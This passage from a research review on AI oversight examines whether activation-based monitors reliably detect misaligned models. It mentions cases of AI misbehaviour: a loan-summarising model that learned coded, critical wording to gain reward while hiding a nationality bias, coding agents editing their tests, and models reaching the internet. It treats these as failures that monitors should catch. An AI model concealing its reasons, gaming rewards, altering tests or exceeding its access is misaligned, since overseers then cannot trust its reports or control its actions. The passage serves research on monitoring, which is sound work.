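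One case from Smith and colleagues shows how hard labelling can be. A model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, and the training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit of using wording that happened to earn rewards. The researchers expect it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but think the case needs further investigation. Role-play is ambiguous too, since a model told to act as a dishonest trader may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe, which would make a false answer sincere.

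Researchers can get some labels from models they deliberately train to be misaligned, because they know how they trained them. Smith and colleagues consider these models promising but don't think they solve the problem, since researchers still have to establish what such a model believes and why it acts as it does. These models may also be unusually easy to detect, because narrow training data tend to leave a strong trace. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving their model no examples of the final behaviour, but they still chose the wording of each environment to favour the reasoning they wanted to study.

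A monitor can also learn the wrong thing from plausible labels. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests partly detected alarming language. On the independent prompts, they flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and they beat a classifier that saw only the text by just 0.03 to 0.20 in AUROC.

The best available substitute is to validate monitors on natural failures that are less serious but easier to confirm. For example, a program can verify that a coding agent edited its tests, and a network log can confirm that a model reached the internet. Developers could check whether a monitor detected such incidents without having been calibrated on them. As with false alarms, showing that the miss rate is below 5% would take 59 independent incidents with no misses. That still wouldn't establish that the monitor could detect strategic deception, but if it missed confirmed incidents,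 there would be little reason to trust it on hidden ones.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

Developers can also change the model itself so that later probes have more to read. Dingeto added small linear predictors, called heads, to a model during training. Each head tries to recover chosen content from the activations, and the model learns to make this possible while it learns to predict text:

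total loss = language-modelling loss + w · head loss

The weight w sets how much readability matters. In Pythia-160M, newly trained probes then detected the presence of 64 chosen content words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a control model. The language-modelling loss rose by about 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20, which lowers that probability by roughly 13 to 18%, so making much more content readable can substantially worsen the model's predictions.

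An early version with 512 words also shows why the heads need an independent check. Most of the words were absent from any given text, so the heads could get a low loss by always predicting "absent". Training appeared to succeed, but a fresh probe found nothing new to read. Balancing the loss between common and rare outcomes fixed this.

Readable activations can be used to check written explanations. Dingeto changed individual claims in the descriptions from a released natural language autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, and found that only about 2% of the specific claims detectably affected the reconstruction. The test undercounts claims that matter, but it suggests that a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the details are accurate. With the heads, an independent probe separated true claims about the chosen content from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, up from 0.82.

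This evidence is promising, but it comes from a very small model and concerns words rather than dispositions. The heads need correct answers to learn from, and nobody can label a hidden goal as reliably as a program can supply the words in a text, so the method faces the same shortage of ground truth. Training the heads also shapes the representation that developers want to monitor, which is why Dingeto evaluated that representation with probes that were not used in training. A stronger test would be to train larger models with and without the heads, then introduce an unwanted change that the heads' training had not covered.

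### From published tests to frontier training

The table compares the models and training methods in the studies that bear most directly on whether activation monitors remain reliable.

| Study | Parameters | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues | 7 to 14 billion | Supervised fine-tuning, mostly LoRA |
| Duan | 2 and 7 billion | LoRA and quantisation |
| Tsatsos | 7 to 32 billion | Distillation and chat training |
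| Heidari and colleagues, across stages | 7 and 32 billion | Several stages of post-training |
| Nabi | 0.6 billion | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |
| Dingeto, readable content | 160 million | Continued pre-training |

The gap goes beyond model size, because most of these studies compare a few finished versions of a model, whereas a developer needs readings throughout a training run. Only Nabi's main result concerns reinforcement learning, and that study tested a distinction between types of question rather than a harmful disposition.

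Some work from 2026 comes closer to frontier conditions. Experiments on Kimi K2.6 used reinforcement learning on agent tasks and produced a change that matters for safety. However, each run lasted only 20 steps, and the published measurements of the change come from the model's behaviour and written reasoning, not its internals. OpenAI's measurements of monitorability in its own large runs also concern written reasoning, and accounts differ on whether its activation classifiers run during frontier reinforcement learning. Outsiders would learn most from knowing how many alarms the classifiers raised in such a run, how many of those alarms investigators confirmed, and how many incidents were found in other ways.
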